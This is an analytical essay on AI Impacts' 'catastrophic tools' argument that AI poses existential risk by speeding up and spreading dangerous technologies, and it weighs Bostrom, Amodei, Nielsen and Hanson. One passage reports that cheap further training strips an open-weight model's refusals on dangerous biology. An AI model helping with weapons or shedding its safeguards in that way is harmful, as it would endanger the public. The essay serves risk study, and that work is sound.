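# AI Impacts' argument for existential risk from catastrophic tools

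## What the AI Impacts page says

The catastrophic tools argument is one of several arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. According to this argument, advanced AI will endanger humanity by speeding up the development of other dangerous technologies and bringing them within reach of more people. The argument does not require an AI system to have bad goals. The system could do exactly what its users ask, and the harm would come from what they asked for, or from something they made with its help and failed to contain.

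The name comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded in 2014 to answer questions about the future of AI that bear on present decisions. It works out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. Grace is its lead researcher, and AI Impacts intends its pages for continual revision, more like encyclopedia entries than finished papers. Grace is also the primary author of the page that sets this argument out, AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, with Nathan Young and Josh Hart as co-authors. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.)

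The page is one of ten in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. The list covers AI agents with the wrong goals, the analogy with a cleverer species, loss of control to AI systems that decide better or faster than people do, clashes between human values, catastrophic tools, systems that nobody understands, destructive competition, the size of AI's effects, and expert opinion. Grace and her co-authors warn that the arguments overlap. Some use different concepts to describe the same way the same disaster could happen, so readers should not count them as ten separate dangers. The list defines a risk as existential if it threatens human extinction or a drastic and lasting loss of human influence over the long-run future. A war or a pandemic that killed a billion people would not qualify unless it also led to one of those outcomes.

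The page's suggested citation gives 2024, and Grace last edited the page on 9 August of that year. Four days later, Grace and Young (2024) posted a snapshot of the whole list on the AI Impacts blog in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The citation is weak evidence of when the text was first written. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) came out in September 2021 but also has a 2024 citation now, after its authors added it to the list. A notice at the top of the tools page still warns that it is incomplete and under active work, but the work seems to have stopped. In May 2026, the change log of the AI Impacts wiki showed only one page edited since December 2024, and that page was about a survey.

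### The premises and the conclusion

In paraphrase, the argument runs:

1. Some technologies other than AI would apparently endanger humanity if anyone developed them.
2. AI will make the development of harmful technologies markedly faster.
3. AI will markedly widen access to harmful technologies.
4. Therefore, AI development poses an existential risk to humanity.

The argument's first premise is that technologies capable of causing catastrophe are possible. AI Impacts cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, and engineered plagues and molecular nanotechnology (the so far hypothetical building of things atom by atom) as future examples. It infers that there are probably other such technologies, and suggests powerful weapons, computer attacks and means of manipulating people. It calls the whole class "catastrophic tools".

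The premise about speed concerns how soon such tools arrive. In a caption on the list page, AI Impacts notes that the physicist Leo Szilard saw in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, five years before the discovery of fission. AI Impacts suggests that advanced AI would amount to a great surge of intelligent effort, which could discover several world-ending technologies in quick succession. Governments had some time to respond when there was one such discovery in a generation, but they might not if there were several in a few years.

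The premise about access concerns how many people can obtain a dangerous technology once it exists. A state with a large scientific establishment can now build things that a small group cannot. If AI supplies the expertise that small groups lack, more people could do great damage even if nobody invents anything new.

The opening premise is about technologies that would endanger humanity, but the premises about speed and access are about "harmful" technologies, a much larger class. AI could produce many better tools for computer fraud, which are harmful, without bringing an engineered plague any closer. The argument needs the claim that AI would speed up or spread the humanity-threatening technologies in particular. The summary argument does not include that claim, but it is in the version about accelerated discovery, which says AI will probably hasten all of the technologies in question.

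### Two neighbours on the list

The best-known argument for existential risk from AI is about misalignment, that is, AI systems pursuing goals that their makers or users did not intend. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* has people building AI systems that pursue goals, failing to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and then losing control of the future to them because the systems are more competent. Suppose that researchers solved this problem, so that every AI system did just what its user intended. The misalignment argument would lose its central premise. The tools argument would lose nothing, and its premise about access might even get stronger, because an obedient assistant is as useful to a murderer as to a doctor. (A system that reliably refused to help with weapons would be another matter, but refusal and obedience are different achievements.)

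AI Impacts is also more careful about misalignment than about tools. It begins the misalignment argument by stating two assumptions: that humanity will at some point build AI at least as capable as any human at nearly all tasks, and that nobody will take special action to reduce the risk. It calls the result "suggestive but not watertight". The tools page doesn't begin with assumptions or a caveat like these. Its argument plausibly requires less capable AI, since a system that was very useful in a laboratory might be enough. But it surely needs something like the assumption of inaction, because governments could restrict dangerous research or the AI systems that help with it.

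The other related argument, human non-alignment, is easier to confuse with the tools argument because both are about AI giving power to people. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty today. Given vastly more power, the utilitarian might replace humans with systems that efficiently produce pleasure, while the Christian might devote most resources to the glory of God, and each would regard the other's future as a terrible loss. So people who agree about small improvements may disagree sharply about how to use all available resources. The tools argument doesn't need such deep disagreement among decent people, only a destructive technology and a few people who would either use it deliberately or handle it badly.

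A commenter on the AI Impacts blog post complained that at least half of the arguments were very poorly defined, and asked how the types of risk differed in what would reduce them. The answer is fairly clear for these three. Misalignment calls for work on the goals of AI systems, and human non-alignment calls for some way of sharing power among people who want different things. Catastrophic tools call for better defences and for controls on the dangerous technologies and on who can use AI to make them.

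### The steps left out

Does the conclusion follow? Read as a claim that catastrophe is likely, it does not. Between "AI speeds up and spreads dangerous technologies" and "humanity is lost" stand at least four further steps, none of which appears among the premises:

- Somebody actually builds the tool.
- Somebody uses it, or it escapes.
- The defences against it fail.
- The result is existential and not only terrible.

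The premise about speed is relevant to whether anybody builds the tool, and the premise about access is relevant to whether anybody builds or uses it. Neither is relevant to the defences or to how bad the result would be. The opening premise mentions only "a risk to humanity", which leaves the severity open, and the word "existential" first appears in the conclusion.

It is worth seeing how much hangs on these steps. For any one tool, the chance of an existential catastrophe is a product:

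P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(used or escapes, if built) × P(defences fail, if used or escaped) × P(result is existential, if defences fail)

If each factor were one half, the product would be one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. If each were one tenth, it would be one in ten thousand. These numbers are illustrative, but a person could accept every premise on the page and use either set of values.

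Wider access complicates the calculation because it multiplies the attempts. A thousand independent attempts, each with a one in ten thousand chance of ending in catastrophe, give a combined chance of nearly 10 per cent, which is why the premise about access is alarming. However, the attempts are not fully independent. If a given tool cannot kill everyone, or if one good defence stops it, every attempt fails for the same reason. More attempts make it more likely that somebody uses the tool, but they have much less effect on whether it could end humanity at all.

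### The weaker reading

On a more charitable reading of the conclusion, "poses a risk" may mean only "raises the chance of a bad outcome", as a frayed cable poses a risk of fire in a house that will probably never burn down. Nobody would then have to show that the four missing steps are likely, only that each is possible and that AI makes the whole sequence more probable.

That is very likely what the authors mean. An older overview on the same wiki, AI Impacts' *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, contains an earlier version of the argument, about AI that helps people with destructive aims. A July 2024 version of the overview says that such arguments raise the chance of disaster "but not massively". The tools page, which Grace last edited 25 days after that overview, has nearly the same sentence but says it is "not clear how much" they raise it. So the authors acknowledge that they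 don't know how large the effect is, and they seem to have become less sure that it is small.

Even the weaker reading needs a premise that the summary lacks, which is that AI helps destruction more than it helps safety. AI could speed up dangerous technologies and still lower the total risk if it did more for vaccines, detection and other protection. AI Impacts acknowledges this when introducing the versions of the argument, citing reasons to expect AI to "differentially worsen the outcomes of technological progress", or to favour destructive users. But the premises leave out "differentially". Adding it makes the argument close to valid, but also much harder to establish, because the argument then depends on a comparison between attack and defence.

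A conclusion this weak would also apply to universities and the internet, which speed up research and spread knowledge, but which few people call existential risks. Whether AI is an existential risk depends on how large the increase is, and the premises describe it only as "markedly", without a figure. AI Impacts makes the same point about misalignment, where Grace and her co-authors write that whether the argument succeeds is a quantitative question, not an analytical one.

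### Four versions, and where the objections are

Below the summary, AI Impacts gives four versions of the argument, each with its own reason for expecting harm:

- **Accelerated discovery:** AI brings dangerous technologies forward in time, and a danger is worse if humanity meets it sooner.
- **Vulnerable world:** AI, or something it helps to invent, may let small groups destroy on a huge scale without giving anyone else the means to defend themselves.
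- **Unpopular projects:** large undertakings have always needed many willing workers, which held back the most destructive ones, and AI removes the need.
- **Catastrophic accidents:** the more very powerful technologies there are, the likelier it is that one of them goes disastrously wrong without anyone intending it.

Two versions of the argument, accelerated discovery and accidents, need only the premise about speed. The vulnerable world and unpopular projects versions depend mainly on AI changing who can do what. Someone who doubted that AI would widen access to weapons could still accept the first two.

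The page gives counterarguments to three of the four versions of the argument. Accelerated discovery has one, that AI also hastens protection. The vulnerable world has two, that the size of the effect is unclear and that AI may be no worse than other technologies that speed up progress. Unpopular projects has one, which also concerns the size of the effect. The accident version has none, which is odd because it is the shortest of the four and has the least support on the page.

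Two more objections appear on the list page and in the blog post by Grace and Young, but not on the longer tools page. The first is that people may develop a catastrophic technology and never use it, and the second is that technologies able to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. These objections bear more directly on the argument's missing steps than anything on the tools page.

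AI Impacts may have planned to add more detail. Each version links to its own "main article", but searches for the four titles don't find these pages. A site map of the AI Impacts wiki doesn't show them either, although it doesn't list the contents of the folder that holds the tools page, so they could be there. Most likely nobody wrote them, in which case the few lines under each heading are all that AI Impacts has published on how the versions work.

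## The case for the argument

The AI Impacts page leaves out most of the reasoning needed to judge the four versions of the argument. Other writers have supplied much of it, usually without the page in mind.

### Less time to prepare

The accelerated discovery version of the argument depends mostly on its last step, that a danger is worse if it comes sooner. If humanity must face engineered plagues anyway, it is not obvious why it would matter whether they arrive in 2035 or 2085.

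People can try to use the years between the idea for a dangerous tool and the tool itself to reduce the danger, but Leo Szilard's attempt is not very encouraging. Nick Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk in September 1933, after reading that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". The bomb was built nearly twelve years later. Katja Grace studied what Szilard did in the meantime, long before she wrote the tools page, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarised her findings in *New report* (2015). Szilard secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, but this neither kept it secret nor interested the military. He had more success in persuading physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper and several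 countries started weapons programmes. Grace concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the Germans were far behind for other reasons.

The years after the bomb are therefore better evidence for the value of early warning than the years before it. By Bostrom's count, only nine states had nuclear weapons 73 years after Hiroshima, partly because of treaties, and no group outside a government was known to have ever had one. Governments built those controls while bombs were still extremely hard to make. They would not have that time if several such weapons appeared in one decade and all were easy to copy.

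Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discusses a more recent case in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). In 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned against creating a hypothetical kind of synthetic organism that might, at worst, destroy all other life. Their report estimated that its creation was one to a few decades away. The early warning worked as intended. According to Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025), many researchers who had been working on the basic elements gave up the work publicly. Amodei worries that an AI system far more capable than those of early 2026 could find out how to make the organism much sooner, and help somebody do it.

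There is also reason to expect that more intelligence would uncover more dangers. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that people usually find powerful new weapons by understanding where to search, not by chance. Without knowing the physics, it sounds absurd that two inert lumps of metal could destroy a city when they meet. It sounded absurd to Admiral William Leahy, who predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen's later essay describes advanced AI as a "supercharger" that might quickly find things humanity would otherwise have taken centuries to find, or would never have found. The last possibility is the worst for humanity, because AI would then add a new danger rather than make an existing one arrive sooner.

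### The urn of inventions

The vulnerable world version takes its name from Bostrom's paper. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, not careful policy.

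Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that Szilard had discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, since other physicists would have found it independently. Banning the materials would have been close to impossible. Sooner or later some nihilist or extortionist would have destroyed a city, and then others would have followed. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, but nobody knew that in advance, and Bostrom concludes that humanity was lucky.

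The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The world is in that condition while three things are true of it:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody strongly opposes.
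- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Whether a weapon is a black ball depends on both how destructive it is and how easy it is to use. If five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive, so the bomb might not quite count. If such a group could instead make a biological weapon in that time that could kill billions in a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. A weapon that could destroy only one city would also count if it were so easy to make that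 hundreds of people made one.

Advanced AI might help create a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, or it might itself be one. It might also turn an existing, moderately harmful technology into a black ball by giving a small group the skill that used to require a national laboratory.

This version of the argument also requires that other people lack an adequate defence. Bostrom suggests that there may be no technology that protects against nuclear explosions. Amodei thinks defence is harder than attack in biology, because a contagious disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised quickly across huge numbers of people. He accepts that future technology could shift the balance towards defence.

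Bostrom treats the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The worry predates his name for it. In 1945 Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society could continue to exist or must inevitably destroy itself, and the Alignment Forum's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes his speech as an early statement of the idea. Nielsen uses "Friendly World Hypothesis" for roughly the opposite view, that capabilities that make ruin near-inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He suspects that much disagreement about existential risk comes down to which of the two hypotheses people believe.

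Even if the hypothesis is true, it is not enough to establish AI Impacts' conclusion. Bostrom counts an event as devastating if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. He mentions a stricter hypothesis about existential catastrophe but chooses a lower threshold because he is interested in whether drastic preventive measures could be justified. Anyone who uses his paper to support the tools argument needs the stricter hypothesis.

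### Ability and motive

Amodei's essay contains probably the best account of why wider access would be so dangerous. Mass killing takes both the ability and the wish to do it, which rarely occur in the same person and may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to cause an epidemic on purpose is likely to have a doctorate, discipline and a promising career, and so a lot to lose. The people who most want to kill at random tend to lack the skill and patience. Rare exceptions include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs through the post and evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years.

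A little arithmetic makes the point clearer:

people with both = population × P(motive) × P(ability, given motive)

If one person in a million has the motive, a population of eight billion includes 8,000 such people. If one in 100,000 of them also has the ability, the expected number who have both is 0.08, which most likely means nobody. If AI raises the share with the ability to one in a hundred, the expected number is 80. The figures are invented, but they show how the danger could grow a thousandfold without anybody becoming more malicious. The negative correlation between motive and ability keeps the share with the ability small today, and AI would raise that share.

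Amodei imagines a machine that guides an average person through a process lasting weeks or months, rather than one that only recites facts. It would help when something goes wrong, much as technical support does with a faulty computer.

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that people who could carry out such an attack may choose not to. Months of patient work might not suit most disturbed individuals, and a disease may well infect the person who releases it. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". Terrorists with an ideology have spent years preparing attacks, and a wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had more than 10,000 recruits, many of them well educated. After an electoral failure in 1990, its leaders went from predicting the apocalypse to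 trying to cause it, but their weapons programmes had limited success. Nielsen fears that AI would increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

Amodei claims that once an attack becomes widely possible, there is a serious risk of a major one over some years and across millions of people, with deaths "potentially in the millions or more". He would bet against one happening immediately. An attack on that scale would be appalling, but not in itself existential.

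### Projects that needed many hands

The vulnerable world version typically concerns a lone attacker. The unpopular projects version also covers dictators and anyone else whose plans are too large for a handful of people. Needing labour makes a project harder to carry out if most people would refuse to join, and harder still if people would try to stop it, because any recruit might reveal the plan. Projects to cause great destruction face both problems.

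If each recruit has an independent 1 per cent chance of going to the police, a plot that needs 500 people has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret, while a plot that needs five has a 95 per cent chance. If AI did the work of the other 495, it would remove nearly all the protection that comes from ordinary people's consciences, even if it gave the plotters no new knowledge.

Amodei makes a similar point about governments. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and there is often a limit to how inhumane those people are willing to be. Rulers with enough capable AI would not face that limit. He compares an AI "country of geniuses" that obeys whoever hires it to mercenaries.

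However, the need for willing workers has been a weaker safeguard than this version of the argument implies. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, justified their work by the danger that Germany would build one first, but as Bostrom notes, they continued after Germany's defeat. States have used patriotism, secrecy and fear to find workers for terrible projects, so AI would probably make the most difference to groups that can't rely on these. This version also requires AI that can do more than give good advice. Someone using a system that only answers questions would still have to recruit people for the physical work, whereas someone using a system that can direct laboratory equipment, order supplies and run robots might not.

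### Accidents

In the catastrophic accidents version, disaster can happen without anyone intending it, and Bostrom's paper gives examples that AI Impacts leaves out. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which showed that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom suggests that humanity was lucky the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one.

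Faster invention alone would bring accidents closer together without making more of them. If each powerful new technology had a one in a thousand chance of causing a fatal accident, a hundred of them would carry a combined chance of about 10 per cent, whether people invented them over two centuries or ten years. To add to the total risk, AI must either produce technologies that nobody would otherwise have invented or leave people less time to check each one.

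The second of these seems quite likely. Oppenheimer's team had three years between Teller's question and the test. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to settle the matter. He thinks they might have gone ahead, for fear that Germany would not wait. Strictly, this would be a failure of coordination between rivals, as Bostrom classifies it, and not pure bad luck. The distinction hardly matters for the accident version of the argument, since nobody in this example wants the disaster.

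### Why well-behaved AI would not be enough

AI systems that refused to help with weapons would prevent much of this. Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that such systems would not remove the danger. His essay is perhaps the most direct defence of the tools argument, although he doesn't use that name. He assumes artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at almost any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world.

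People will want AI that understands reality as deeply as possible, because the benefits are immense. But deep understanding can serve bad purposes as well as good ones. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and Nielsen doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons. Developers can train a system to withhold the dangerous parts, but somebody has to decide which parts are dangerous, and armed forces, open-source groups and idealists about truth will not all agree. Understanding reality is also a simple target with an objective test, while acceptable behaviour depends on a social consensus that keeps changing. So Nielsen expects unrestricted systems to be easier to build than restricted ones.

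Users can also remove a model's restrictions. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and modify) far more helpful with dangerous biology. Every sufficiently capable system, not only the best ones, would therefore have to refuse such requests, even if its owner wanted it to comply. The alternative would be for some institution to keep the systems that comply out of use.

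More controversially, Nielsen also argues that work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, may increase the danger by making AI easier to sell. In the mid-2010s, Paul Christiano, the co-founder of AI Impacts, began developing a method of training AI systems on human feedback. This method made ChatGPT polite enough to be a hugely successful product, which helped start a race between companies. Nielsen believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely. He admits this is a very strong statement and says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

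One can accept the argument about refusal without accepting this. A method that makes AI both safer and more popular might do more good than harm, and Nielsen does not estimate either. He also uses "existential risk" as shorthand for events that would "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, so he, too, often defends a weaker conclusion than the one on the AI Impacts page.

### The three people AI Impacts cites

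On its wiki's list page, AI Impacts says that Holden Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio "probably endorse" the argument. In their blog post, Grace and Young say only that the three have "favorably discussed" it. According to a note on both pages, Nathan Young thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that each person had endorsed the argument at the time of the quotation. If the three cases are independent, the chance that all three had endorsed it is about 50 per cent.

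Karnofsky comes closest to supporting the argument. He wrote *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2016 to explain why the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research and charity, would make AI risk a priority. In it, he said that AI might speed up the development of enormously powerful technologies, and that in the wrong hands the potential damage was "nearly limitless" and perhaps permanent. This covers both the speeding up and the severity, but it depends on AI speeding up a powerful enough technology by enough. AI Impacts' quotation also omits the important qualification that follows. Karnofsky went on to say that misuse should not dominate thinking about AI any more than it does for other powerful technologies, though he thought it worth asking what groundwork people could lay against it.

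The passage AI Impacts quotes from Amodei, about AI widening "the set of people who can wreak havoc", comes from his evidence to a United States Senate subcommittee in July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) divides the risks of AI into short-term, medium-term and long-term ones. The passage concerns the medium term, which he put at two to three years away, and there he warned of "large-scale destruction", particularly through biology. He discussed existential risk under the long-term heading and tied it mainly to systems that act with increasing autonomy, though he added that people could misuse those as well. In his spoken statement, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he called the biological danger a grave threat to national security. So in 2023 Amodei clearly endorsed the argument's premise about access, but he did not obviously endorse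 its conclusion. His 2026 essay, which discusses an organism that might destroy all life, would be a better source for AI Impacts to cite.

The citation of Bengio is the weakest of the three. The words attributed to him come from the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which he chaired and to which 75 experts contributed. A disclaimer at the front states that the report does not represent the views of the Chair. The passage is also a weak endorsement. The report said that some experts were worried about AI and weapons, that there was "no strong evidence" that the systems of the time posed this risk, and that future large-scale threats were hard to rule out. Later editions, beginning with the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describe growing evidence, but AI Impacts could not have known that in August 2024.

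AI Impacts could have quoted Bengio's testimony from the same hearing as Amodei's. Bengio told the senators that severe risks could come from "malicious actors using AI systems to achieve harmful goals" as well as from misaligned systems. He then listed four factors for governments to focus on, and the first was who has access to powerful AI.

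## Four counterarguments and the replies to them

AI Impacts gives each of its counterarguments a sentence or two and answers none of them. Most of the best replies come from people who were arguing about something slightly different.

### Building a tool and using it

AI Impacts points out that developing a potentially catastrophic technology may not make its use very likely. Nine states have nuclear weapons, for example, but nobody has used one in war since the United States dropped two in August 1945. Governments should be even less tempted to use a weapon that could end humanity, because it would kill the people who ordered its use along with everyone they wanted to protect.

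Private attackers may hold back too, which Amodei considers the best objection to his own fears about biology. He says a biological attack requires patience, endangers the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent groups. Defenders could also discourage attackers. In 2026 researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), they regard public health preparations partly as a deterrent, presumably because people are less likely to attempt an attack that will probably fail.

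Amodei replies that one attacker is enough. The nuclear record is reassuring about a handful of governments that could expect retaliation, but much less so about thousands of small groups, some of them hard to trace or willing to die. Having a career to lose doesn't guarantee restraint either. Amodei cites Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out a series of biological attacks in 2001.

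A disaster can also happen without anyone wanting one. The vulnerable world version of AI Impacts' argument includes people who would risk destroying humanity "for other aims". For example, a government might build a doomsday weapon purely as a threat and then lose control of events in a crisis.

The objection is therefore fairly strong if only a few governments can make the weapon, but weak if millions of people can. However, one user is enough only if the tool could cause an existential catastrophe in a single use.

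### Help for the defenders

AI Impacts objects that if AI contributes general intellectual labour, it should also speed up the work that reduces these risks. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) gives examples. AI can summarise thousands of scientific studies in seconds and spot unusual patterns of disease across unconnected human, animal and plant health records. It could also help develop medical treatments faster.

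An older version of the objection treats advanced AI itself as the remedy. Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Karnofsky wrote, built a simple model from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, with 5 percentage points of that from AI. The model spread the other 14 points evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100, and assumed that safely developed AI would make them negligible once it arrived. If AI came five years sooner, the other risks would fall by about 0.8 percentage points. Speeding up AI would then do net harm only if it raised the risk from AI by more than that, which is about 16 per cent of its original level.

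Open Philanthropy had little confidence in the survey's figures and concluded only that the net effect was unclear. The model's assumption that safe AI removes the other risks is a more serious problem here, because it amounts to assuming that the tools argument is wrong. According to that argument, AI that does exactly what its users want could make those risks worse.

A different calculation avoids this. Suppose, for illustration, that without AI a dangerous tool would arrive in 20 years and a good defence against it in 40, and that each year with the tool but without the defence carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The chance of disaster over a gap of n years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

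| | Tool arrives | Defence arrives | Gap | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Year 20 | Year 40 | 20 years | 18% |
| AI speeds up both fourfold | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 years | 5% |
| AI brings only the tool forward, by 15 years | Year 5 | Year 40 | 35 years | 30% |

The tool arrives in year 5 in both cases with AI, yet one is much safer than a world without AI and the other much more dangerous. An earlier arrival is therefore not always worse, because the risk depends on the length of the gap between the tool and the defence. AI can lower the risk even if it speeds up the defence less than the tool. If it sped up the tool fourfold and the defence only twofold, the gap would be 15 years and the risk 14 per cent, still lower than without AI.

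But the yearly chance may not stay at 1 per cent. If AI also let four times as many people attempt something terrible each year, the chance might rise to 4 per cent. A five-year gap would then carry a risk of 18 per cent, which would cancel all the benefit of the faster defence.

Which case is closest to reality depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders. The term comes from military studies and has several senses. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on computer security, uses it to mean how much each side has to invest to win. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that it can also refer to the extent of the damage, or to difficulty and efficiency. The choice of sense matters here because defenders who stopped 999 of every thousand attacks with little investment would be winning by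 the first measure, but could lose everything to the remaining attack if it spread by itself.

Biology seems to favour the attacker. RAND's Casey Aveggio and colleagues examined the question in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), and Richard Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, summarises the five asymmetries they found. Four help attackers:

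- Diseases can spread faster than vaccines and treatments, as Amodei also argues.
- A small amount of something dangerous costs far less than billions of doses of vaccine.
- An attacker needs only one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- An attacker who fails can try again, while defenders can't afford to let a single pandemic through.

Defenders have more money and better facilities than attackers, and they can mostly work in the open. But these advantages could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and less centralised, according to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a commentary on the RAND study.

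Moulange infers that tools which help attackers and defenders equally aren't good enough. AI that designs proteins can improve a vaccine or a pathogen about as easily, so the existing asymmetries favour the pathogen. Better models for the defenders might not fix this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable protein-prediction system may not easily find a cure for something harmful developed with a weaker one. Moulange is more hopeful about methods for tracing an engineered organism to the laboratory that made it, since these deter attackers without helping them.

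Defence also has slow steps that attack lacks, such as clinical trials. The computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use medicine as an example of how institutions limit what AI can achieve. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety. They want to make trials faster, but until that happens, a fourfold speed-up of the whole defence looks optimistic.

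The outlook is better in computer security, where Amodei thinks defence might keep up with attack or even overtake it, given enough investment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a Google AI agent that searches for software flaws reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. The counterargument defeats the simple claim that hastening a danger makes it worse, but it is weakest for biological attacks, which are much more likely than computer attacks to kill large numbers of people.

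### How large is the effect?

AI Impacts says that the unpopular projects version "poses an effect, but says nothing about its strength", and makes much the same objection to the vulnerable world version. The objection is serious because even a tiny increase in risk would satisfy the weaker reading of the conclusion.

Another illustrative calculation shows that the premises are compatible with very different levels of risk. Suppose that 10,000 people are able to cause a disaster and that each has a one in a million chance of doing so in a given year. The total risk is about 1 per cent a year. Suppose AI then raises the number of capable people to ten million. If the newcomers are as likely to cause a disaster as the original 10,000, the expected number of disasters is ten a year, and at least one is almost certain within the year. If each newcomer's chance is instead one in a billion, the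 total risk is only about 2 per cent a year.

The same thousandfold increase in access can therefore either double the risk or make disaster nearly certain, depending on how dangerous the newcomers are. Amodei's point about ability and motive suggests that today's experts are unusually safe, in which case a newcomer's chance of causing a disaster could be higher than one in a million. His point about patience suggests that few of the newcomers who want a disaster would finish the work. Even the lower risk is worrying, since 2 per cent a year comes to about 18 per cent over a decade.

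Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is sceptical of the popular belief that the world is becoming more vulnerable to small groups, having looked for evidence and found none. People warn that individuals can do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but when Hanson wrote his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he had yet to see anybody produce a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

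Hanson cited two other writers in support. Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

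The remark about support teams is also the best reply to Hanson. If the worst weapons need many skilled people, and this has kept small groups from becoming more destructive, then a technology that supplies the skill could end that pattern, and past data would not predict the change. A reader of Hanson's post raised a related problem with measuring lethality per dollar, since thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. Similarly, people can download an AI model without paying the large sum somebody else spent training it.

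Still, anyone who makes this reply concedes that they are predicting a break with the past, so they have to show that the break is coming and how big it will be. They can't show this just by pointing out that an unknown effect could be large.

Hanson also worried about what people would do in response. Bostrom suggests that very effective preventive policing and strong global governance could stabilise a vulnerable world, and says almost nothing about their drawbacks, which he considers well known. Hanson replied with the lawyers' maxim that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme but unlikely scenarios call for more government and others for less, and weighing them against each other is very hard. Amodei's essay gives Hanson's worry some force. Powers strong enough to stop every possible attacker would be very useful to a tyrant, and Amodei thinks the use of AI to seize power is probably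 a considerably greater worry than its use by small groups for destruction.

### Other technologies speed up progress too

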